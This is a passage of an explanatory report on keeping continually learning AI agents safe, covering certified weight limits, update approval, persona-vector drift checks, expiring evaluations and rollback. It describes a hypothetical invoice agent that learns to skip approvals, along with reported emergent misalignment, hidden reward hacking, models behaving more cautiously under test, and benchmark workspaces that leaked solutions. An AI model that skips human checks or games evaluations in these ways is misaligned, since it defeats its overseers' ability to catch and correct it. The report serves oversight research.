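Cartridges are most like written notes, since each one has its own file and a source that people can read. Adapters are easier to remove than memory slots but harder to divide. A developer can avoid having to divide an adapter by training a separate one for each customer or type of work, if someone decides on those categories beforehand.

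Being able to remove a part of these designs doesn't make that part readable. Suppose the invoice agent's adapter has learned to read dates correctly but also, because the firm rewards speed, to skip approvals. The developer can remove the adapter in seconds, but no one could tell from its 65,536 numbers per matrix that it should be removed. After removing it, the developer still wouldn't know which learned behavior caused the problem, so retraining on the same invoices with the same reward could bring the problem back.

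Being able to remove a part is most useful when something else, such as a complaint, a failed test or a monitor, has revealed a problem. Developers can also test whether a particular part is responsible by switching it off and checking whether the problem stops.

### Reading a change in the weights

Switching a part off is a simple case of comparing a model before and after training. A developer who keeps an adapter separate always has both versions available. Researchers can compare the two versions' answers or their activations (the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text). If the activations differ most when the invoice agent processes a request for approval, researchers have good reason to investigate how it now handles approvals.

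The result depends on which inputs the researchers try. Gupta and colleagues compared their models on Wikipedia text and trivia, and note that other abilities, such as following instructions, may have changed differently. Researchers who tested GPT-4o only on programming tasks before and after the insecure-code training would have missed the emergent misalignment. Differences in activations also need interpreting, because they show that the model handles a text differently but not necessarily why.

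Asking the model what it has learned would be more convenient. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers train an adapter using many artificial weight changes and correct descriptions of their effects. A developer can then attach this adapter to another fine-tuned version of the same model, and that version describes how its fine-tuning changed it.

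With this method, models accurately reported hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had given them in one test and accurately summarized new knowledge in another. Goel and colleagues call these results proofs of concept. If the method worked reliably on real updates, the developer of the invoice agent could ask for a description after each round of training. A description such as "I now read all dates with the day first" would alert the developer to an overly broad rule before the agent misread the date on an American invoice.

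The adapter learned from artificial changes, so its descriptions may be less accurate for changes unlike any of them. A true description can also be incomplete, and the developer has no list of everything the model learned to check it against. The descriptions therefore seem better suited to suggesting what to test than to showing that an update is safe. If a description includes skipping approvals, the developer can give the model a few large payments to process and check whether it skips approval for them.

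Other researchers want to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each unit depends on only a few others. A person can then follow a calculation along the remaining connections. Sparse memory finetuning, by contrast, changes few weights at a time but leaves the network as densely connected as before. The main disadvantage of weight-sparse transformers is that they tend to need much more compute to train to the same ability, because AI chips are designed to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. A developer also has to choose this design before pretraining, whereas anyone with access to a finished model's weights can add an adapter.

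Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns. During training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how every weight should change. Sparse memory finetuning blocks the gradient for all but a few slots, which it chooses by how much the text uses them. With gradient routing, people instead choose which weights a text can change based on its subject. For example, they could label all texts about dangerous viruses and let those texts change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. The invoice agent's developer could store what the agent learns about payments in one group of weights and what it learns about handwriting in another.

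This depends on the labels. If some texts about viruses have no label, the rest of the network learns from them what the developer wanted to keep out of it. Deleting the reserved weights can also remove some harmless knowledge, such as related parts of medicine. The developer would know that a certain group of weights learned from payments, but those weights would be no easier to read. The developer would still have to test the agent to find out whether it had learned to check payments or to skip the checks.

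## Limiting, testing and undoing updates

A developer who can't read a weight update can still limit how far it moves the weights, hold it back until someone approves it, test the system afterwards, and return to an earlier version if it causes trouble. In the earlier example of the invoice agent whose firm rewards speed, a round of training produces an update that would make the agent ask for approval less often.

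### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to set a limit in advance. The developer first chooses something the model must keep doing, such as answering 90% of a certain kind of question correctly. The method then searches for a region around the current weights in which every possible setting meets that requirement. A connected region T that contains the current weights qualifies if

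for every θ′ in T: average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

Here θ′ is one possible setting of all the weights, x is an input and y is the correct answer. The function φ measures how badly the model does, and δ is the highest average value of φ the developer will accept. When a training update would move the weights outside T, the method replaces them with the nearest weights inside it, a step called projection.

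In the simplest version, each weight gets its own permitted range, so the region is a box. An invented example with two weights shows how this works. Suppose a small part of the invoice agent decides whether to ask for approval by calculating

score = w₁ × amount in thousands of euros + w₂ × (1 for a new supplier, 0 for a known one)

The agent asks when the score is above 1. In the version the firm tested, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1.0. The developer wants the agent to keep making the correct decision on three test invoices, and tries a box in which w₁ can range from 0.3 to 0.8 and w₂ from 0.8 to 1.4.

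| Test invoice | Correct decision | Score with the tested weights | Scores possible in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000, known supplier | Ask | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| €1,000, new supplier | Ask | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| €1,000, known supplier | Don't ask | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

No setting in the box changes any of the three decisions, so the box is safe for these invoices. Training for speed would now set w₁ to 0.6 and w₂ to 0.2. With those weights, the €1,000 invoice from a new supplier would score 0.8 and the agent would pay it without asking. The method keeps w₁ at 0.6, which is within its range, but raises w₂ to 0.8, the nearest permitted value. The invoice then scores 1.4, so the agent still asks before paying.

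The box also rules out some harmless updates. With w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.3 the agent would decide correctly on all three invoices, but the method would still change both weights to 0.8. A different box, with w₁ from 0.5 to 0.95 and w₂ from 0.55 to 1.4, is equally safe and would leave w₁ at 0.9. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes for the same model and let training use whichever suits the new task best.

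A real network has too many weights to check like this, so the method passes the ranges through the network. At each layer it calculates the lowest and highest value each number could take, and at the end it has a worst case for every test example. This needs at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, as long as the developer applies the projection every time. Under that condition, even someone who deliberately fed the agent misleading invoices could not push its average performance on the protected task below the limit.

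However, it covers only the behaviour the developer specified. An invoice for €2,400 from a known supplier scores 1.2 with the tested weights, so the agent asks for approval. If w₁ falls to 0.3, which is still inside the box, the same invoice scores 0.72 and the agent pays it without asking. To protect refusals or honesty, a developer would need test examples that represent them well, and these are much harder to write than examples of correct invoice entries.

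The developer also needs a safety margin, because a limited set of examples might be unusually easy. With N independent examples and a confidence of 1 − β, the worst-case error rate on the examples must not exceed

δ − √(log(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer would have to find a region whose worst-case error rate on the examples is at most about 6.1%.

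So far, the method has protected fairly simple models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied it to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and to the last part of a larger image classifier. For their tests with language models, they trained a single layer to classify embeddings as hate speech or not. The embeddings came from models made by OpenAI, Voyage and other companies, which they left unchanged. They then updated the layer on five other collections of hate speech. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, sometimes with a small loss on the new one.

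These results don't show that the method could protect a chatbot's refusals while its deeper layers learn. The calculated ranges become wider than necessary as they pass through more layers, so the calculated worst case is soon much worse than anything the network would really do. To keep the guarantee, the method then has to prevent almost any change to the early layers.

Even in small networks, the limit can prevent a lot of learning. In one experiment, a network learned two digits and then had to learn two more without forgetting the first pair. With an ordinary safe region, its accuracy on the new digits was only 20%. The researchers raised this to 73% by freezing 82.5% of the weights and training only those that mattered most for the new digits, but they needed sample data from the new task to choose them. Without that data, the best average was 39%. Results varied widely between runs.

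The space for learning also shrinks as tasks accumulate, since the weights must stay within the safe regions for all earlier tasks. A developer who keeps examples of those tasks can instead calculate a new region around the current weights. Computing time is a smaller problem. Training on two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds without it, and calculating the region accounted for 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

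Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original's:

loss = loss on the task + λ × KL divergence from the original model

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tested this in two families of language models trained on example answers. A larger λ generally meant less drift in the models' alignment. Stopping training early is unlikely to work as well, because considerable drift can occur by the time the model has learned the task. The penalty can be applied to a whole language model, which is not yet possible with the certified region. But it guarantees nothing, because training will still produce an undesirable change if that change improves the score by enough to outweigh the penalty.

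### Approving updates before they take effect

An approval step can accept good updates and reject bad ones, whereas limits restrict all updates alike. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output that led to it. If the invoice agent tries to pay a new supplier without asking and the bookkeeper rejects the payment, the agent tries again and learns only from an attempt she accepts. According to the post, this probably wouldn't reduce capability much.

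Training an agent only on accepted work still rewards it for getting work accepted, and that reward can be strong. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers had a small model, Qwen3 4B, attempt planning tasks, threw away the failed attempts and trained the next version on the rest. Within five generations, the model did more than twice as well as the original in every domain they tested. The paper warns that when users do the selecting, their choices act as an implicit reward that developers may find hard to control. If the bookkeeper approves most entries without reading them closely, the agent learns to produce entries she will approve, even if they are wrong.

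A developer can also screen the data before training. Harmful material can arrive in pieces that each look harmless, so collecting a week of data before training on any of it would help by giving the filter more to compare.

Filtering out harmful content isn't enough, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of what changes a model's character. One study compared training topics across six models and found that bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most harmful. It also found that long training on harmless instructions, which a content filter isn't designed to remove, weakened the models' resistance to sycophancy.

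### Watching for drift with persona vectors

To detect the effects of data that looks harmless, developers can examine the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for sycophancy, researchers have the model answer the same questions in a sycophantic and in a neutral way, average the activations for each, and subtract:

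v = average activations in sycophantic answers − average activations in neutral answers

They can then measure how far any other activations extend in this direction. The developer of the invoice agent could take this measurement on a fixed set of prompts after each update, and a steady rise would suggest that the agent was becoming more sycophantic. Before each update, the developer could also measure the training examples and set aside those whose activations extend unusually far along v.

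Blocking such a direction during training can prevent some unwanted changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on certain narrow data made a model give misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking one persona direction during the same training kept the rate close to zero. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024% with the block and 25.3% without it.

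The blocked direction overlapped considerably with the direction for the model's normal assistant character, and this overlap might have explained the result. The researchers therefore removed the overlap and blocked only what remained, and the model still gave no misaligned answers. The effect is striking for such a small intervention, but the researchers knew which direction to block. An agent that learns to skip approvals might change along a direction that nobody has thought to look for.

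The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar check for safety training. If researchers had identified, say, the 50 features inside a model that make it refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This would be faster than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal that a safeguard was weakening while the model still passed its tests. The Initiative acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, because current methods describe a model that stays the same. Persona vectors have this weakness too, because after many updates the model may represent sycophancy differently, and the old vector would then measure something else.

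### A little character training before each release

A developer who notices drift can discard the update or correct the model. Character training could serve as a regular correction. *a list of research directions in character training* describes one procedure, in which a stronger model answers with a description of the desired character in its context, and the model in training learns to answer similarly without the description. That model then trains on its own reflections about the description and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself.

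*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could require some of this training throughout deployment. For example, under a protocol like that of Jackson and colleagues (2026), a model could receive a small amount of character training every day before it returns to users. In Cursor's five-hour cycle, this step would fit between changing Composer's weights and testing the new version, but Cursor's published description of the cycle doesn't include it.

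According to the same post, frequent retraining will probably have some advantages for safety. If an agent misbehaves in an unanticipated situation, its developer could quickly train it to handle that situation better, which might work more reliably than adding another line to its instructions. But methods that teach skills well during deployment may not teach values as well, and there is little published evidence either way. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the subject as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

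Regular character training could also make drift harder to detect, much as safety training hid the misbehaviour of Anthropic's reward-hacking model in chat-like tests. If a developer gives the invoice agent a little character training each night and tests it each morning with questions similar to those in the training, good answers are only weak evidence of how it handles payments. The developer should also test it on realistic invoices, with the bookkeeper away and a supplier demanding money.

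### Gathering updates into tested releases

Screening, character training and testing all take time, so it makes sense to do them for many updates together. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts online content by quality and is updated this way. Each new version of its model starts from the previous one and trains on a batch of selected cases. The developers then test it on unseen cases from the next month. They also run it in the background on live cases, without its decisions taking effect. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the target measures and stays within fixed safety limits.

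These limits need to stay fixed. If developers compared each monthly version only with the one before, they might accept a one-point loss every time, and after a year the model could be 12 points worse than the version they first approved.

The main disadvantage is delay. If the bookkeeper corrects how the agent reads a date, the correction could take a month to reach the weights, and the agent would need a note until then. This is reasonable for many lessons, because the note is useful immediately and the developer can decide later whether to train the lesson into the model.

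Releasing updates in batches also doesn't prevent the company from using untested versions internally. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that developers will keep an agent with unlimited updates mostly for internal use, give a few trusted partners access to it for difficult research, and release snapshots to everyone else as often as they can test them thoroughly. The public would use only tested versions, while the company's staff would work with an agent that had changed since its last test. If that agent helps to build the next model, the untested changes could have serious consequences even if they are never released to the public.

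### Why a test result expires

Suppose a government institute spends three weeks testing a model and finds that it gives little help with biological weapons. If the model keeps learning, users get a slightly different version every day, and the institute's findings become less reliable over time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes this by saying that the evaluation "has a half-life". The model might get better at exploiting software flaws just from legitimate discussions with security researchers. It might also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer testers more cautiously than ordinary users.

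Developers can test a model continuously as it learns, but if it also learns from the tests, it could learn to pass them without becoming safer. Developers can avoid this by switching off learning during tests and never training on the test conversations, although the model may still encounter descriptions of the tests elsewhere.

The Initiative suggests that developers could retest a model whenever it moves a set distance from the version they last evaluated. They would also log what the model learned, and each report would state how long its findings remain valid. These proposals replace the idea of a version, which becomes vague when a model changes constantly. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, as an example of a practice that assumes a fixed model.

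A rule for retesting needs a measure of how much the system's behavior has changed. This is difficult because a language model can behave differently on the same task twice even when nothing about it has changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. The spread of results is the baseline. If the invoice agent normally asks for approval on 88 to 94 out of 100 large invoices, a result of 89 next month is little evidence of a change, but 70 is a reason to stop the agent and investigate.

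Detecting rare misbehaviour requires much larger tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. At that rate, a test with 100 independent answers would miss the problem about half the time. The rate also doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. An invoice agent routinely produces structured data, so a conversational test could underestimate how much it has changed.

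### Testing where a system might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing after every update is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They want evaluators to study trajectories, the ways a system's behaviour can develop over time. Before release, evaluators would try to find out which behaviours the system could develop and how likely each one is. After release, they would try to predict how each copy's behaviour will change.

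One proposal for testing before release is a trajectory sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of a system learn over long periods. Evaluators write some of the inputs, including hostile ones. Simulated users supply others and react to what the system does, and sometimes the system chooses its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave.

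For the invoice agent, the developer could simulate 300 firms for a year each. Some would have careful bookkeepers, some would approve everything, and a few would receive invoices from fraudsters. The developer could then see at which firms the agent stopped asking for approval, and after how many months.

Developers could also use these records to train a monitor to predict the system's later behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. The monitor should also report how certain its predictions are, and raise an alarm when a copy of the system becomes unpredictable or someone seems to be deliberately steering that copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention an early example in which Bigelow and others used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence accumulated in its context. That work covered learning within a session,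 which is much easier to study than months of changes to weights or notes.

Both tools may run into problems known from other changing systems. One is chaotic sensitivity, where tiny differences grow until prediction becomes useless, as in weather forecasting. If two copies of the agent differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour and the difference doubles every day, it will exceed 1 after ten days. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only one day.

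A system's behaviour may also settle into any of several stable states, called attractors. For example, two firms might use the same agent to make payments. In the first, the bookkeeper answers requests for approval quickly, so the agent keeps asking and fills its memory with examples of asking. In the second, the bookkeeper is on holiday during the agent's first two weeks. The agent finds that work goes faster without approval, saves notes saying so, and later retrieves them whenever it makes a payment. Both agents are now stable, so observing the first for longer would not reveal how the second behaves.

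Simulation can reveal a problem through a single bad trajectory, but it can't prove that no problem exists. If all 300 simulated firms turned out well, up to about 1% of real firms could still turn out badly, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 customers, that would be up to about 1,000 firms. This calculation assumes that the simulated firms resemble the real ones, but an attacker has no reason to behave like a simulated user and could look for inputs that the sandbox left out.

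Pacchiardi and colleagues present these as possible obstacles whose severity nobody has measured. They recommend first studying today's agents, which already learn through context and notes, to find out how often chaos and multiple end states occur. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open question which monitors can detect drift early enough to contain it before small deviations add up to something unsafe.

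### Designs that are easier to predict

Developers could also choose learning methods that make prediction easier. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies of a system closer together whenever they learn from the same experience:

distance after the update ≤ c × distance before it, where c is less than 1

With c = 0.9, at most about 12% of an initial difference is left after 20 shared updates. This makes the agent more predictable, because small measurement errors matter less over time and copies that start differently end up alike. But the agent also loses some long-term memory, because the influence of any single experience fades, including that of a useful lesson it has no occasion to repeat.

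Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates to what the monitor can reliably account for. If forecasts for the invoice agent are reliable for three months, the developer could then freeze or reset its learning and test it again.

Finally, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which pause learning or undo recent updates when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. Pausing is easier, since the agent can keep working with what it already knows. But a pause may not be enough, because harmful behaviour can continue long after the inputs that caused it have stopped. For example, an agent that has learned to skip approvals will keep skipping them while learning is paused.

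### Returning to an earlier version

Undoing an update requires a record of what the system was like before. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes good practice in a much simpler system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. The system retrains its model every night and saves each result as a numbered version that cannot be changed. A pointer sets which version other programs load, so an engineer could return to last week's model by changing the pointer. The system keeps old versions only for a limited time.

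That time should be longer than it usually takes to discover a problem. If the firm deletes old versions after 30 days and its accountant finds the missing approvals at the end of the quarter, every remaining version may already have the fault. Keeping every version of a large model takes a lot of storage. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy every five hours would add nearly five terabytes a day. Adapters need far less space, and a developer who has kept one separate can remove it without a saved copy of the whole model.

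Restoring the weights alone may not restore the earlier behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model can also depend on a search index, definitions in the data or how the system prepares its inputs, any of which may have changed since. It recommends recording everything that each released version depends on and rolling back the whole configuration.

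For the invoice agent, the configuration includes the weights, notes, instructions, tools and scaffold. Suppose the developer restores last month's weights but leaves the notes in place. The agent reads a note it wrote last week, "Payments to regular suppliers don't need approval", and keeps skipping approvals. Restoring the whole configuration avoids this but also loses the month's useful lessons.

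### Lessons built on other lessons

Firms will therefore often want to delete one bad lesson and keep the rest. Suppose the agent wrongly notes on Monday that a paper supplier's invoices never need approval. On Tuesday it writes a tool that pays them automatically. On Wednesday it compares the firm's suppliers and notes that office supplies are low-risk. On Friday the developer trains the model on the week's completed payments. The following week, the bookkeeper finds and deletes Monday's note, but the tool, the note about office supplies and the new weights remain.

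A developer could prepare for this by recording which earlier notes were in the agent's context each time it wrote a new note or tool. When someone deleted Monday's note, the system could then list the later notes and tools that might depend on it. The list would probably be too long, because an agent has many notes in its context that it doesn't use. It could also miss a connection, for example if the agent learned the same false rule from the payment history instead of the note. Still, a person could check 20 listed items more easily than a month of memories.

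Subtracting the exact change that a lesson made to a model's weights doesn't fully remove the lesson's influence. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each lesson moves the weight halfway toward a target. A bad lesson with the target 8 moves the weight from 0 to 4, and a good lesson with the target 6 then moves it from 4 to 5. If the developer subtracts the 4 that the bad lesson added, the weight is 1. Without the bad lesson, the good one would have moved the weight from 0 to 3. The good lesson added only 1 because the bad lesson had already moved the weight closer to the good lesson's target.

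The reliable remedy is to restore the version from before the bad lesson and retrain it on everything that came later except the bad data. In the example, this gives 3, the correct result. The developer must have kept the later data and must repeat the training. Some systems need this remedy more than others. The hardware predictor in *Look Before You Launch* trains each night on only the last 30 days of records, so a bad record drops out of its training data after a month. In *PinSieve*, each version starts from the previous version's weights, so an old mistake can persist after the data that caused it is gone.

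Retraining has a further limit, because the agent's actions under the bad lesson also shaped the data that came later. While the invoice agent was paying the paper supplier automatically, the bookkeeper never saw the invoices and so never corrected any of them. The records therefore show weeks of payments without complaints. If the developer deletes Monday's note, restores the old weights and trains on these records, the agent may learn the same lesson again. To prevent that, someone has to go through the payments and mark the ones that should have needed approval.

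## Does keeping learning in text cost capability?

If an agent could learn as much from notes as from training, developers would have little reason to change its weights after release. Earlier results are mixed. GEPA mostly did better than GRPO, but Biddulph and Carroll's prompts sometimes scored lower than reinforcement learning. None of these models learned several tasks in a row, and Byrnes's case for training rests on thought experiments. Several studies from 2026 come closer to a direct test.

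### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its invoice agent should learn from corrections by writing notes or by training on them. It could test each method on a separate copy of the agent, giving both copies the same starting model, the same corrected invoices and the same amount of computation for learning. If any of these differed, the firm couldn't tell whether the method made the difference.

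A test on the same afternoon would favour whichever method memorizes fastest, so the firm should give both copies other work, such as payroll, before it tests them on invoices again. The test should include suppliers that neither copy has seen, because repeating a correction takes less skill than applying the rule behind it. The firm should also compare written notes with the kind of training it would actually use. For instance, if it would keep the weights inside a certified safe region, any learning that this limit prevents counts against training.

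*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) expresses the effects of delay and of new tasks as two averages:

- backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (score at the end − score just after learning the task)
- forward transfer = average over later tasks of (score just before learning the task − score of the original model)

If the agent scores 90% on invoices after a month of invoices and then 75% after a month of payroll, its backward transfer is −15 points, so it has forgotten something. If the month of invoices alone raised its payroll score from 50% to 58%, its forward transfer is 8 points.

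### Eight methods on one small model

The study ran eight methods on Qwen3 8B with the model's reasoning mode switched off. Two methods, GEPA and ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), learn through text. ACE keeps a playbook of short lessons and edits it entry by entry. Four methods train all the weights. The other two are Cartridges and a method that adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them. The study set the same compute budget per stage for every method, but the budgets were probably only roughly equal, because the text methods called commercial models over the internet and Cartridges followed its own recipe.

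In the first test, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage. ACE also lost its gain during that stage. Training did better over the whole sequence. One training method, SDFT, trains on new examples while pulling the model toward the answers its previous version would have given. It was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

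GEPA never changes the model's weights, but it can still lose performance on earlier subjects because it carries one prompt from stage to stage and rewrites it for each subject. Each subject also had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could have failed on finance even though the model's knowledge of finance had not changed. A developer could have saved the finance prompt and loaded it again for finance questions. The result is therefore better evidence against keeping everything learned in a single prompt than against keeping it in text.

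The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which did best in the first test, did much worse in this one, and its score on the stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

The paper's appendix gives good reason to distrust these numbers. Many of the "changes" only reformatted or reordered entries, and the scoring gave no partial credit. In a cleaned version of the test, SDFT no longer damaged the stable facts, but only GRPO and SDPO, another method that trains the weights, did better than the original model on the changed facts. Both scored about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model, which is a small advantage for training. But neither text method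 could look anything up, and an agent with the current article on file could have copied the new fact from it.

In the third test, the model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Each report contains only a weak hint, so the model had to combine evidence from about 500 reports a year, from 2015 to 2020. GEPA wrote general advice on financial analysis and did worse on later years. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But by the end of the sequence, only one future year is left, with 50 test reports, so 62% is about 31 correct answers instead of the 25 expected from guessing. GRPO got worse, which suggests that training doesn't automatically help when feedback is this noisy.

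In the last test, agents carried out chains of actions in simulated web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised the success of Qwen3 32B on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3 8B from zero to 40.0%. These gains aren't comparable, because the models differ in size and the smaller one learned from a larger model's successful runs. The playbook's test also had no held-out chains, so some of its gain may have come from chains it had already covered.

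The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. It also notes that larger models, or models in reasoning mode, may behave differently. This caveat matters more for learning in text than for training, because an agent needs to reason well to write a useful note or decide when an old one applies.

### Full histories compared with memory systems

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models. Its agents work through sequences of tasks: they fix 19 bugs in two software projects, map radio transmitters from 90 scans, estimate survival from 20 sets of patient data on a fictional disease, answer 40 questions about a database, play 120 hands of poker and make 12 rounds of sales forecasts. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by doing the tasks.

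In the database, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent may run up to 15 trial queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so remembering such oddities helps. After question 20, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains, and an agent that relies on its memory will keep using it. In poker, the opponent switches between three styles of play and later returns to two of them.

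To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without memory of earlier problems:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

The table shows the systems tested with GPT-5.4. On the overall score, 0% is GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the best possible result. For example, a system that improves the result from 40 to 55 out of 100 gains 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%.

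| System | How it remembers | Overall score | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Keeps the whole history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | Extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex | Continues one conversation and compacts it when it gets long | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | Updates a playbook after each problem | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
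| Notepad | Updates structured notes at every turn | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Plain context had the best overall score, but Mem0's gain was almost the same, and the margins of error are wide (about 9 points for plain context and 6 for Mem0). Codex ran only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern, gaining 25.4% with plain context, 23.9% in Claude Code and 18.2% with the notepad.

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. In poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) when it treated every hand as new, 340 with the full history, and only 115 with its own notes. In sales forecasting, the same notepad produced the best result of any system. This may be because a growth rate stays useful for years, while a note such as "this opponent never folds" becomes misleading as soon as the opponent changes.

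Agents also failed to use notes they had. In the 15th set of patient data, one agent had to estimate survival rates for 28 groups of patients whose defining traits weren't recorded in that set. It had seen data on such traits in earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as belonging to a different study, submitted the same three rates for all of them, and scored almost nothing. A better store of memories would not have helped, because the agent already had the relevant material.

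Asawa and colleagues found that summarizing experience often loses something useful. All the systems they tested learn through text, including the one that keeps the full history, so the results don't show whether training the weights would have kept what was lost.

### Many kinds of work in one memory

Plain context did well when each sequence ran separately. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) randomly mixed the same six sequences with 97 conversations between a bank and its customers, for a total of 398 problems. An agent in a real company might get a similar mixture, such as an invoice followed by a customer complaint and then a bug report.

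They compared an agent without memory, an agent with one shared history of up to 100,000 tokens, and two designs with a router. The router is a language model that reads each new problem and assigns it to an existing memory or starts a new one. Every memory is a plain history in the simpler design, while the router in the full design can also choose among four other kinds of memory. The table gives the cost of one run and the average score, which is on a scale similar to the original benchmark's but with a maximum of 1.

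| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate memories of several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.06 ($40) | −0.03 ($200) | 0.21 ($91) | 0.21 ($61) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 ($89) | 0.17 ($456) | 0.39 ($170) | 0.46 ($126) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.06 ($129) | 0.09 ($709) | 0.21 ($212) | 0.24 ($223) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 ($162) | 0.17 ($914) | 0.34 ($425) | 0.40 ($317) |

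One shared history was hardly better than no memory, and with Opus 5 it was slightly worse, although it cost more than five times as much. Just sorting the histories by type of work gave most of the improvement. This supports the earlier suspicion that GEPA forgets because it uses one text for every subject.

Of the five kinds of memory, only the plain history and ReasoningBank, which saves short strategies drawn from successes and failures, are ordinary text. The other three are statistical models. For sales forecasts, a program fits a regression to past results and puts its prediction into the agent's context. On the patient data, where the router nearly always chose a statistical memory, the full design beat separate histories with every language model. Some numerical lessons therefore seem poorly suited to sentences, but they don't have to go into the language model's weights either.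 A regression is separate from the language model, so someone can delete it, and a statistician can usually interpret its coefficients even if the bookkeeper can't.

The router also made mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.7 divided the 97 bank conversations among 86 memories, so in most conversations the model could use nothing it had learned from the others. When Philip and colleagues assigned the memories by hand, the score rose by only about 0.01 for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 0.07 for the other two models.

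Philip and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark's original coding task. The agent's workspace contained the project's later history, including solutions to the bugs it was supposed to fix, and the tests meant for grading were already installed. Nobody knows whether any agent used the solutions or the tests. In the original sales task, agents could save programs and notes in their workspace regardless of their memory system, which makes the systems harder to compare. Philip and colleagues fixed both problems, so their scores on these tasks are more reliable than the earlier ones and not directly comparable with them.

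### Lessons that are hard to find or hard to write

An agent can't store a lesson in its instructions until something has found the right words. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when searching for better prompts works. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write instructions for a second copy whose weights stayed fixed. Scores rose steadily on the instruction-following test IFBench but didn't rise at all on 30 competition mathematics problems. The prompt optimizer GEPA showed the same contrast.

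The explanation lies in how much the scores of different prompts vary:

expected variance of measured scores = variance from luck in the answers + variance from real differences between prompts

If the model solves problems half the time and answers each of 30 problems twice, luck alone typically moves a prompt's score by about 6.5 percentage points, so a search would rarely detect a real two-point difference between prompts.

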